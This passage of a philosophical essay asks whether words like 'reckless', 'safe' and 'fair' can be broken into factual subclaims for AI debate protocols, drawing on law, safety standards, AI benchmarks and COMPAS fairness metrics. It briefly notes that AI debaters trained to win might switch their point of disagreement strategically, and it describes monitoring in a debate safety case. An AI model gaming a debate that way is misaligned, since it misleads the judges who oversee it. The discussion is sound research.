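Simons also considers a reading on which the threshold varies. In *People v. Hall*, a Colorado court held that whether a risk is substantial depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Pointing a revolver with one bullet at someone's head and pulling the trigger creates a substantial risk of death, even though the chance is only one in six. A high chance of very minor harm probably does not count as a substantial risk. On this reading, the judge has to decide how serious it is for a child to have slightly more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The EPA says there is no known safe level, but she cannot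 infer from this how bad a small excess is.

The threshold may even depend on whether the risk was justified. Simons quotes a footnote in the Code's commentary suggesting that a smaller risk might be enough if there is "no pretense of any justification" for taking it. The judge would then have to consider whether the risk was unjustifiable to decide whether it was substantial, so the two subclaims would not really be separate.

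Australia's federal criminal code borrowed the phrase "substantial risk" from the American one. According to *5.4 Recklessness*, an Australian Attorney-General's Department guide for legal practitioners, the drafters seem to have chosen it for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning". The same standard has to cover both murder and trivial offences, so this vagueness may be useful in a criminal code. Alice and Bob can avoid it by agreeing on a number for this one case.

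### An unjustifiable risk

Alice can greatly narrow this element by comparing reopening at once with the best alternative. The expected number of young children above the target is 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 without the wood chips and 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 with them, so the council's decision added 1.2 expected cases. In return, the town saved $20,000 and the children gained two weeks at the playground, or 120 × 3 × 2 = 720 visits.

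These numbers all come from measurements, estimates or simple arithmetic, and the debaters could break each one down further, for example by examining the contractor's quote or the consultant's model of how children swallow soil. But a judge who accepted every number would still have to decide whether the savings and additional visits justified the extra cases.

Alice might try to divide this question again by asking an economist how much the extra lead would reduce the children's future earnings, then comparing that sum with $20,000. But someone would have to decide whether lost earnings are a good measure of the harm to a poisoned child, and how much two weeks of play are worth. Her new subclaims would contain the evaluative terms *good measure* and *worth* in place of *unjustifiable*.

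The Code's drafters ran into this problem. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains Hawaii's version of the definition, quotes their comments on a 1955 draft. The drafters listed what a jury should weigh, including the nature and degree of the risk and the purpose of the conduct, but conceded that nobody can put the final value judgment into words without begging the question. The jury just has to evaluate the conduct and decide whether to condemn it.

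The drafters' failure to define recklessness in purely factual terms is strong evidence that facts alone cannot settle what counts as reckless, because the drafters wanted precision and had no stake in the philosophical dispute. But they were writing one definition for every kind of crime. A rule that covered only contaminated playgrounds could be much more specific, so their failure does not show that a purely factual rule for that case is impossible.

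### A gross deviation

Suppose a survey finds 30 towns with similar soil and similar warnings. Of these, 26 covered the soil or kept their playgrounds closed, and 4 reopened them at once. The survey is good evidence about what a law-abiding council *would* do, which sounds like a factual question.

It is less clear that the element is only about what people usually do. If 26 of the 30 towns had reopened at once, Alice could still argue that most of them had behaved badly. Putnam made the same objection to defining *courageous* by the accepted standards of courage. Bob could instead argue that a poor town should not have to meet the standard of rich ones. The Code does not specify what the person's "situation" includes. The Hawaii commentary suggests that blindness would count but temperament would not, and leaves finer distinctions to the courts.

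Even if the debaters agree on the standard, they still have to decide whether the council's departure from it was *gross*. The survey shows that the decision was unusual, but not how bad it was. Simons calls this part of the test "objective", meaning that it does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. A test can be objective in this sense and still require an evaluation.

Later drafters have changed these elements but still require an evaluation. The Australian code drops the gross deviation requirement but keeps *unjustifiable*. A draft in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* drops *unjustifiable* but requires that the conduct "grossly deviates" from a reasonable person's standard of care. Simons suggests removing *substantial* but keeping *unjustifiable* so that juries can make "a broad evaluative judgment".

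The table shows the main leaves of Alice's argument.

| Element | Leaf | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious disregard | The five councillors read the letter before voting | Emails and minutes |
| Conscious disregard | They believed there was a real chance of harm | Their messages and testimony |
| Substantial risk | There was an 80 percent chance that some child would exceed the target | Soil samples and a model of exposure |
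| Substantial risk | A chance of 80 percent is large enough | A threshold that someone has to choose |
| Unjustifiable risk | Wood chips would have prevented 1.2 expected cases for $20,000 and two weeks' delay | A contractor's quote and the same model |
| Unjustifiable risk | The savings and the extra visits did not justify those cases | An evaluation |
| Gross deviation | 26 of 30 similar towns acted differently | A survey |
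| Gross deviation | The council fell far short of the proper standard | An evaluation |

### Changing one fact

Alice's argument relies on the fact that 120 children would visit the playground three times a week. Each visit adds to their exposure, so a more popular playground makes the council's decision look worse.

Now suppose that whenever the playground is closed, the children play on a vacant lot whose soil contains 1,500 ppm of lead. The councillors know this and have no way to keep them out. Each visit to the playground then replaces a visit to a more dangerous place. The children still visit the playground three times a week, so the judge should still accept the leaf, but it now supports Bob because more frequent visits strengthen the case for reopening the playground at once.

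An atomist, who thinks that a reason always counts in the same direction, could reply that Alice chose the wrong leaf. She should have said that reopening increased the children's *total* exposure to lead. That claim would count against the council in either version of the story if it were true, but it is false in the second. This is a good repair, and the new claim is still factual. But Alice would see the need for it only once she knew about the vacant lot, and another unexpected fact might require another repair.

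The repaired leaf is still not quite right, because under the Code only the circumstances known to the councillors count. If they had never heard of the vacant lot, the lot would not help to justify their decision, even though reopening the playground happened to protect the children. The debaters would also need a leaf about what the councillors knew.

The comments on the 1955 draft contain a similar example. An operation that will very probably kill the patient would otherwise look reckless, but it may be justified if the surgeon reasonably believes that the patient has no safer chance.

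### Banning the word "reckless"

Alice and Bob might agree about everything that happened and disagree only about what *reckless* means. The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a method for finding out. It begins with William James's example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk always stays between them. People arguing about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to dispute once they see that the answer depends on what "go round" means. He goes round it if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left.

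Chalmers's method has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not merely about words. If there isn't, it probably was.

The result of applying this to the playground depends on what Alice and Bob disagree about. Suppose first that nobody on the council opened the letter. Alice calls the council reckless because the councillors ought to have read it, while Bob says that people can be reckless only about risks they know of. If they cannot use *reckless*, *careless* or *foolhardy*, they may find that they agree about what the councillors knew, what they should have done and how much blame they deserve. In that case, their dispute was verbal. Chalmers suggests marking the two senses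 with subscripts. The council was not reckless₁ (ignoring a risk it knew about) but was reckless₂ (ignoring a risk it knew about or ought to have known about).

In another version, Bob thinks the wood chips would hardly have reduced the children's exposure. The ban on *reckless* doesn't affect this disagreement, because they can still argue about whether the chance would have fallen to 1 percent.

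Finally, suppose they agree on every number and on what the councillors knew. Alice says, "The council ought to have waited two weeks," and Bob denies it. They still disagree despite the ban, but now about *ought*. If they ban *ought* as well, they can restate the disagreement using *right*, *justified* or *worth it*. If they ban all these words, they have no way to state what they disagree about.

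The third step has an exception. Chalmers thinks that some disputes reach "bedrock", where no more basic words could make the disagreement clearer, and he suggests that some disputes about what people ought to do are of this kind. So when Alice and Bob can no longer restate their disagreement in factual terms, it may still be a substantive disagreement rather than a verbal one.

The restated disagreement only has to be part of the original one, so the method does not require a definition of *reckless* and could work even if *reckless* is shapeless. Breaking up a dispute is easier than breaking up a claim because Alice and Bob can ignore everything they agree on, whereas a definition has to cover every possible case.

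But the result applies only to the two people arguing. Another pair might disagree about something else, and AI debaters trained to win may not have a fixed disagreement. Bob could dispute the effect of the wood chips until he is about to lose, then switch to disputing the meaning of *reckless*. To prevent this, the rules would have to require him to state at the start which sentences he rejects.

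Philosophers also disagree about which concepts are bedrock. Chalmers mentions that some moral theorists think disputes end in words for specific virtues and vices, not in general words such as *ought*. If they are right, "the council ought to have waited" may be no more basic than "the council was reckless", and banning *reckless* might make the dispute harder to understand. Chalmers finds it natural to treat *ought* as more basic than a word like *murder*, but admits he has no conclusive argument against people who see only a web of related words. Elstein and Hurka, who define thick terms using thin ones, have a similar disagreement with the inseparabilists.

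People cannot always drop the word. Chalmers notes that whether an act counts as *torture* can have serious consequences, even when the question is partly verbal. Similarly, if under the town's rules any councillor who acts recklessly loses their seat, the dispute about the unopened letter determines whether five people are removed. Alice and Bob would then have to argue about what the rule means or ought to mean.

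### Asking the judge to evaluate

Once all the factual subclaims are settled, designers can handle the remaining evaluation in four ways. They can leave it to the judge, replace it with a measurable definition, make the verdict conditional on a standard, or exclude questions of value from debate.

If they give it to the judge, she sees the settled facts and answers a question such as "Did saving $20,000 and gaining 720 visits justify 1.2 expected cases?" The Code's drafters expected juries to do roughly this. The question is much smaller than whether the council was reckless, and the judge does not have to work out how lead gets into children's blood.

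The drawback is that the verdict depends on the judge's values, so two careful judges could accept the same facts and answer differently. The debaters can also influence her by choosing how to present the facts, since 4 percent sounds much less alarming than 80 percent. The designers could require the debaters to give both figures. They could also have another judge settle the factual subclaims beforehand, because experiments such as Knobe's suggest that people's moral views affect their answers about what someone knew or caused.

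### Stipulating a number

Alice and Bob could agree to call a council reckless if it receives a written warning and then opens a playground with more than a certain level of lead in the soil. The judge would then need only the letter and the laboratory results. Everyone would know the rule in advance, and it would apply to every town in the same way.

But someone has to choose the number, and the history of the US limits shows how much that choice can matter. In January 2024, the EPA lowered its screening level for lead in residential soil from 400 to 200 ppm (EPA, *FAQs*). It set a level of 100 ppm for places with several sources of lead. In October 2025, it dropped the 100 ppm level and raised the removal management level to 600 ppm, which was three times the 2024 benchmark according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Raised Some Screening Levels for Lead in Soil*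 (2025).

If Alice and Bob had tied their definition to the removal level, a council that opened a playground with 480 ppm of lead would have been reckless in 2024 but not in 2026, even though the lead would have been just as harmful in both years.

The EPA said it made the change because the earlier guidance had created uncertainty and slowed cleanups. NSHHC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for safe and healthy housing, objected that children living near soil with between 200 and 600 ppm would lose the protection they used to receive while officials investigated and cleaned up a site. It asked for a removal level of 200 ppm, or at least the long-standing level of 400. The dispute is partly factual, since the two sides may expect different numbers of children to be exposed under each policy. But if no level of lead is known to be safe, toxicology alone cannot determine the right limit.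 Officials also have to decide how much exposure to accept for faster cleanups.

A measurable definition therefore moves the evaluation to an earlier stage, where fewer people may notice it. It can also give the wrong answer in unusual cases, such as the vacant lot. Since people will still hear *reckless* as a condemnation, a verdict of "not reckless" could seem to clear the council when it means only that the soil was below 600 ppm.

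### Verdicts that depend on a standard

The debaters can instead report what follows from each of several standards. Wood chips would have cost $20,000 and prevented an expected 1.2 cases, or about $16,700 per case. Suppose that, under one standard, a council is reckless if it fails to prevent a case it could have prevented for $25,000 or less, even if doing so would have caused a short delay. The council was reckless by this standard, but not by one with a limit of $10,000.

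These verdicts are factual, and Alice and Bob can both accept them while disagreeing about which standard is right. The verdicts also show how much that disagreement matters. If the wood chips had cost only $500, the council would have been reckless by both standards, and nobody would have needed to choose between them.

But a conditional verdict may not answer the question people asked. Residents who want to know whether to vote the councillors out still have to decide which standard to accept. Choosing which standards to list also involves evaluation, since a debater who lists only lenient ones can make the council look innocent. Each standard also has to be measurable, because "reckless by the standard of a reasonable parent" would leave the judge to evaluate what a reasonable parent would accept.

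### Leaving values out

Designers can avoid these problems by using debate only for questions that do not involve values. In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI system that does research for an AI company. They restrict it to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, and exclude questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements".

Yet one of their sample questions is what decision rule or structure is "appropriate" for storing context in software that lets an AI system use a computer. During deployment, the systems would debate whether an action is "the right next action" for answering a research question. Another version of the model would check the finished paper by debating questions such as whether it is "informative".

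*Right* is a thin term, and *appropriate* also seems fairly thin, because it means that something suits a purpose but conveys little about what the thing is like. *Informative* is a better candidate for a thick term. People who call a paper informative mean that it gives readers relevant information they did not already have, and they are usually praising it for this. The praise is epistemic, not moral, much like the judgments of simplicity and coherence that Putnam found in physics.

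Buhl and colleagues do not discuss whether these words are evaluative. They would probably defend the words as harmless because the research question supplies the goal. If a developer asks for software that runs faster without making more mistakes, an appropriate structure is one that achieves this, and experiments can show which structures do. The phrase "some notion of" also suggests they do not mean to exclude every evaluation. They chose the domain because they expect people to have less systematic bias there, and they think moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research. On this defence, a question is acceptable if judges can answer it reliably, even if it contains an evaluative word.

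This is a reasonable defence, and it fits the theory of debate, which requires reliable answers to the leaves but doesn't require the leaves to be factual questions. It works less well when a question involves several goals. Suppose one way of storing context is faster but keeps users' private messages for longer. Whether it is appropriate then depends on how much privacy is worth, which is the kind of question that was supposed to be excluded. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that good taste in research may be hard to defend by deductive argument, and that the checking questions might miss a paper that is true but subtly misleading.

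Someone also has to recognise which questions to exclude. In the sketch, the company logs and monitors developers' conversations with a version of the system that gives advice, partly to keep the questions within scope. A monitor would easily spot "Was the council reckless?" but might not notice that "Which structure is appropriate?" involves a choice between speed and privacy.

The biggest drawback is that many important questions are excluded. A company could not use such a debate to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, if that depends on how much risk is acceptable. The town could use one to estimate how many children would be affected, but not to decide whether the council was reckless.

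### Whether debate could reach the truth about ethics

The UK AISI, the government institute where Buhl and colleagues developed the sketch, also published it as an online post. In the comments, Wei Dai, who has written about how people make progress in philosophy, worried that AI debaters might lead judges to questions unlike any they had considered. People deal with such questions through philosophy, which is slow.

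Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, was more optimistic. He compared philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but works well within a wide range. He thought imperfect philosophical theories could be useful in the same way.

Dai replied that people tend to accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He added that people can see their formal theories fail on some questions but cannot say exactly where the theories succeed. He thought an AI system that relied on Newtonian physics for every physics question would be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries.

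Irving answered that people knew roughly where they had tested Newtonian physics and noticed its limits long before they had a better theory. Similarly, debaters might show that a question lies outside the range where a philosophical theory is trustworthy, even if nobody can yet give the right answer. The protocol could then return no answer. Irving accepted that this would prevent people from using some of the AI systems' knowledge, but he hoped the world would not require perfect answers.

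Another commenter thought Dai was wrong to single out philosophy as a problem for debate. In their view, better debate protocols might help with questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find, but ethics belongs with the questions that have "literally no ground truth", where people can only deliberate and decide what they want to do. They agreed that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but thought this was a separate problem from making debate work.

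The claim that ethics has no ground truth is controversial. It resembles the strong version of the fact-value distinction, which Putnam rejected, and a dispute reaching bedrock does not show that it is true. Whether it is true affects how best to handle the remainder. If there is no truth about whether the extra cases were justified, a conditional verdict leaves out nothing that a debate could have discovered. If there is a truth, the verdict leaves out the most important part, and it would be worth looking for judges who are better at finding that truth.

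Claims about recklessness also do not fit neatly into either of the commenter's two groups. There is a true answer to how much lead the children absorbed, though it is hard to find, and a debate could help find it even if there is no truth about how much risk the council should have accepted.

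## How courts, safety standards and fairness measures split such words

Courts have long had to divide claims like the one about the playground, because different people decide different parts of a case. A jury or trial judge hears the witnesses, and appeal judges check the result using only the record. To decide how closely to check it, appeal judges have to separate what happened from whether it was *fair*, *negligent* or a *hardship*. Engineers divide the word *safe* in a similar way, and statisticians have tried to do the same with *fair*. Their work shows how people can use a word once it has been divided and who ends up making the evaluation, though none of them set out to test a theory of thick terms.

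### Facts, standards and mixed questions

US judges sort the issues in a case into three kinds: questions of historical fact (who did what, when, where, how and why), questions of law (which test the law sets), and mixed questions (whether the facts meet that test).

The Supreme Court explained how to treat mixed questions in a bankruptcy case, *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), reproduced on Justia. Lakeridge owed more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its owner, MBP. U.S. Bank rejected Lakeridge's debt-restructuring plan, so Lakeridge needed the consent of another creditor who was not an "insider". MBP was plainly an insider, so Kathleen Bartlett, one of its board members, sold its claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon with whom she was in a romantic relationship. Rabkin then consented to the plan.

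Whether Rabkin was also an insider depended on whether he had bought the claim "at arm's length". Justice Elena Kagan used the usual definition, a deal made as though the two sides were strangers. In her opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, she called the question of whether his purchase met that definition "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets." Appeal judges should therefore defer to the bankruptcy judge, who had heard the witnesses, and overturn his answer only if it was clearly wrong. But when a mixed question requires judges to work out what a broad standard means, appeal judges should usually decide it afresh, or *de novo*.

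The definition of *arm's length* does roughly what a descriptive equivalent would do for *reckless*, but judges still disagreed about the case. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought MBP's failure to offer the claim to anyone else could be a strong sign that the sale was not at arm's length. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by three colleagues, worried that the lower court might be using the wrong test for insiders. A different test might make the question more legal and less factual, which would give appeal judges less reason to defer. So how factual a question is can depend on a standard that someone has already chosen.

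### When is copying fair?

US copyright law allows people to copy a work without permission if the use is "fair", and lists four factors for judges to consider, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021), Google copied roughly 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java platform so that programmers who knew Java could easily write software for Android phones. A jury found this fair, an appeals court reversed that verdict, and the Supreme Court then ruled for Google.

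The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should defer to a jury's findings about the underlying facts but decide de novo whether those facts amount to fair use. The appeals court had also treated fair use as a mixed question of law and fact, and had accepted the jury's factual findings in Google's favour (Faegre Drinker, 2021). The two courts therefore agreed that the final judgment belonged to judges, but they reached opposite conclusions. Separating out the facts did not remove their disagreement, though it need not have been purely evaluative, since judges also differ about what a statute and earlier cases require.

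The justices also left undecided the subclaim that the code was copyrightable. Dorsey's *Google v. Oracle* (2021), another law firm's analysis, notes that the majority never expressly ruled on it. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito sharply criticised this in dissent. Copying can infringe a copyright only if one exists, but the majority could skip the question because Google would win either way if its use was fair.

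### Hardship and persecution

In two immigration cases, judges disagreed about which questions were factual. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), the disputed phrase was "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". An immigration judge may let a person stay in the country if, among other conditions, removing them would cause such hardship to a close relative who is a citizen or permanent resident.

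Situ Kamu Wilkinson fled Trinidad and Tobago after police officers beat and robbed him, and he stayed in the United States after his tourist visa expired. His seven-year-old son, a US citizen, had severe asthma, and Wilkinson spent almost half his wages supporting him. The immigration judge believed every witness. He found that the asthma was serious and that the boy had been struggling since his father's detention. But he concluded that the hardship did not exceed what normally follows when a family loses a parent and provider.

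Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions unless they raised constitutional claims or "questions of law", so Wilkinson could appeal only if the hardship decision counted as a question of law. Sotomayor, writing for the majority, held that it did, because it was a mixed question of law and fact, and the Court had already ruled that mixed questions count as questions of law under this statute. Courts could therefore review, with some deference to the immigration judge, whether the facts met the hardship standard, but not the factual findings themselves, such as whether Wilkinson was truthful, how ill his son was or how much money he provided. Even if Wilkinson met the standard, an immigration judge could still use discretion to refuse him, and courts could not review that refusal as a question of law.

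Alito, joined by Thomas and Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the hardship decision was "overwhelmingly a question of fact". The only legal part he saw was the meaning of the everyday words *hardship*, *exceptional* and *unusual*. He argued that no legal principle could help a judge apply them, so the judge had to rely on experience of human nature and family life. He added that on the majority's reading, a jury that finds a driver negligent is deciding a question of law.

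What Alito calls a fact includes a judgment about how bad it is for a sick child to lose his father, which few philosophers would call a plain description. The legal distinction between fact and law mainly settles who should decide a question and who may overrule them, and it differs from the distinction between fact and value. A debate designer who copied the legal categories could therefore include an evaluation among the final subclaims, which are supposed to be factual.

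Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) dealt with *persecution*, which an asylum applicant must have suffered or have good reason to fear. Douglas Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman in El Salvador had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill his whole family. He had moved several times within the country, and men had kept threatening him. The immigration judge believed him but decided this was not persecution. Under the rule the judge applied, death threats count as past persecution only if they are "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm", and Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evidence of such suffering. The judge also thought he had been safe when he stayed away from his hometown.

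Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that persecution is a mixed question but held that Congress wanted courts to defer to immigration officials on all of it. A court can overturn the officials' decision only if the evidence would compel any reasonable person to disagree. She saw no conflict with *Wilkinson*, which had settled whether courts could review a decision, not how strictly they should review it.

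Before this ruling, six appeals courts had decided afresh whether the facts amounted to persecution and five had deferred, according to Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access*. Jackson observed that courts trying to separate the facts from the application of the law did not always do so carefully. She cited a decision from each of the six in which judges had deferred on the entire question. Habit or haste may explain some of these lapses, but they suggest that even experienced judges find it hard to separate the facts from how the law applies to them.

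| Expression | Who finds the facts | Who decides whether the expression applies |
|---|---|---|
| *Arm's length* | The bankruptcy judge | The same judge, unless clearly wrong |
| *Fair use* | The jury | Judges, who decide afresh on appeal |
| *Exceptional and extremely unusual hardship* | The immigration judge | The same judge, with deferential review by a court |
| *Persecution* | The immigration judge | Immigration officials, unless the evidence compels any reasonable person to disagree |

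These arrangements are a working model for a debate with separate judges for the facts and the evaluation. But the courts' experience shows only that people can run such a system and reach final decisions. Nobody can measure how often the judges were right, because there is no independent list of which hardships really were exceptional. Reversals by higher courts don't provide that measure, since they replace one judgment with another that has more authority.

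### "Safe" as acceptable risk

Engineers split the word *safe* through its definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees follow when they write safety requirements into international standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. An earlier edition used "unacceptable" instead of "not tolerable". William Lowrance had already written similarly in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. He treated measuring a risk as scientific work, and judging whether it is acceptable as a matter of personal and social values.

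This explains why people can agree on how large a risk is and still disagree about whether something is safe. A 1 percent chance of death may be acceptable in an operation that saves most patients from a fatal disease, but not in a toy.

Guide 51 adds that a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Putnam's objection to defining *courageous* by accepted standards applies to this definition too, because it seems to let a survey settle whether something is safe. For decades, most people accepted the risk from leaded petrol, but the critics who called it unsafe turned out to be right.

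Engineers often turn the judgment into a number. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe how standards for machinery and control systems express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. A committee makes the value judgment when it sets the target for a train's brakes, and whether the brakes meet that target is then a factual question.

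The measured part also involves some evaluation. Engineers usually calculate risk from the probability and severity of a harm, so someone has to decide what counts as a harm and whether one lost hand is worse than ten broken fingers. In Elstein and Hurka's terms, *safe* would contain embedded evaluations as well as a global one.

### What AI safety benchmarks measure

AI developers often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argue that most measure something much narrower than safety. They sorted the benchmarks by hand, so they treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

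They found that 81 percent of the benchmarks test only for risks the designers had already identified, for example by giving a model a fixed list of harmful requests. Most (79 percent) mainly report how often a model passes or fails, so a rude reply and instructions for making a weapon count as equal failures if both fall under the same heading. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

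A pass rate is not even a good estimate of how often a harm will occur, because users make some requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of requests for hateful or toxic content. These rates look similar. After the adjustment, the estimates are about 1 failure per 100,000 user requests for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hateful content. (The paper's figures for two other categories do not follow from its own formula, but these do.)

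The adjusted numbers bring the benchmark closer to a measure of risk, but they do not show which of the two problems is worse. To compare harms, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. They asked experts to weight four levels of severity, and the weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The most severe cases count ten times as much as the mildest cases with a weight above zero. The experts may have had good reasons for these weights, but they could not have derived them from the conversation records alone.

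One of the results shows how the choice of measure can change a verdict. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5 percent of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, largely because they assumed that far more teenagers use it. A parent choosing a chatbot for one child may care more about the quality of each reply, while a health official may care more about the total harm. Both numbers could be correct, but they don't determine which measure *safer* should refer to.

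People also disagree about which harms AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that researchers often define the term broadly, as preventing harm from AI systems, but in practice reserve it for catastrophes caused by future systems, which makes work on bias, privacy and misinformation seem marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition, partly because they expect it to help people reduce more harm. Their argument is about which concept people should use, so a more accurate benchmark could not settle it.

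Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state which harms a benchmark covers and whose values they used to decide what is harmful. They also think designers should treat differences between groups' ratings of the same reply as information, rather than average them away as noise. These changes would make a benchmark more useful in a debate, since Alice could no longer offer "the model passed 98 percent of the tests" as if it meant "the model is safe". Bob could ask which risks the tests left out, and the judge would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

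### The dispute over COMPAS

Courts in parts of the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of the Black defendants and 23.5 percent of the white ones as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 percent of the white defendants and 28.0 percent of the Black ones as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

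Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a rating meant about the same thing for both groups. By ProPublica's own figures, 63 percent of the Black defendants rated as higher risk reoffended, as did 59 percent of the white defendants with that rating. A judge would have had no reason to interpret the rating differently for a Black defendant.

Both sides could accept all these numbers. They disagreed about whether a fair program should make mistakes equally often in each group or give equally reliable ratings in each group.

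The numbers also depend on what counts as reoffending. ProPublica counted new criminal charges because nobody has a record of every crime. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the difference between the groups will look larger in the data than it is.

### Why the measures conflict

Two results from 2016 explain why Northpointe could not simply have fixed the program to satisfy everyone. Alexandra Chouldechova's result is the easier one to derive. Suppose a program flags some people as likely to reoffend. It has these properties in each group:

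- The *base rate* (p) is the share of people who reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the formula that appears in Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*:

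> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates but the program has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both, its false positive rates for the two groups must differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. Their first condition is *calibration*, which means that in each group, 30 percent of the people who receive a 30 percent score reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The other two conditions are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. Dai and Xiao report that a program can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

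An invented example shows the resulting choice. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. The table compares three programs.

| Program | Group | Reoffenders flagged | Non-reoffenders flagged | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | B | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
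| 2 | A | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | B | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | A | 100 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 3 | B | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% | 20% | 5% |

Under program 1, a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Program 2 removes this difference by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B, so that a flag there is no more likely to be right than wrong. Program 3 equalises the false positive rates by missing 300 more reoffenders in group A.

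Another popular measure, demographic parity, requires a program to flag the same share of each group. Program 1 fails it, because it flags 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Dai and Xiao cite a proof by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon that, under demographic parity, the two groups' overall error rates must total at least the difference between their base rates. That difference is 30 percentage points here. Program 1 misclassifies 20 percent of group A and 8 percent of group B, which totals 28, so no program with demographic parity could match its accuracy.

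These results rule out only exact equality. Andrew Bell and colleagues, whose work Dai and Xiao describe, studied 18 real datasets and found that many programs came close to satisfying several measures at once. This is good news for designers, especially where the base rates are similar, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Every number in the table is a fact that a judge could check by counting. The difficulty for a debate is choosing the aggregation rule. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to call a program fair only if the PPV, the FNR and the FPR are all equal across the groups. Then almost no program can be fair when the base rates differ. If they require only one of the three to be equal, all three programs in the table are fair, including the one that wrongly flags an extra 120 people. Any rule between these extremes has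 to give some mistakes more weight than others.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) point out in *Measuring the right thing* that reporting every measure does not avoid the choice. A bank that knows all the numbers still has to decide whether to use the program. They describe simulations by Lydia Liu and colleagues in which a lender approved loans at equal rates for two groups. In a substantial number of them, this harmed the disadvantaged group, because many of its members received loans they could not repay. Equalizing false positive rates did not have this effect.

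These simulations show how facts can help people choose a measure. Someone who favoured equal approval rates to help poorer borrowers might change their mind, so in Sen's terms their judgment was not basic. The simulations would matter less to someone who thinks people have a right to equal access to credit even if some will default.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose choosing a measure in two steps. Designers should first ask what purpose the concept of fairness serves in the situation and pick a more specific idea of fairness that fits that purpose. This might be consistent treatment in a court or equal access to care in a hospital. They should then find a measure that represents this idea well. The procedure gives critics something specific to dispute, but the first step involves a value judgment.

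Dai and Xiao think designers should often keep several conflicting measures of fairness. Different groups understand fairness differently, so dropping a measure can mean ignoring a group's view. They also compare *fair* to Wittgenstein's *game*, a word for activities that resemble one another in various ways but share no single feature. If this is right, no single formula will capture fairness, much as McDowell thought no description would capture chastity. Their advice suits researchers who want to understand a program or train it on several goals at once. But a court that has to use one program or none cannot treat every measure as equally important when different programs score best on different measures.

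### Mixed claims about well-being

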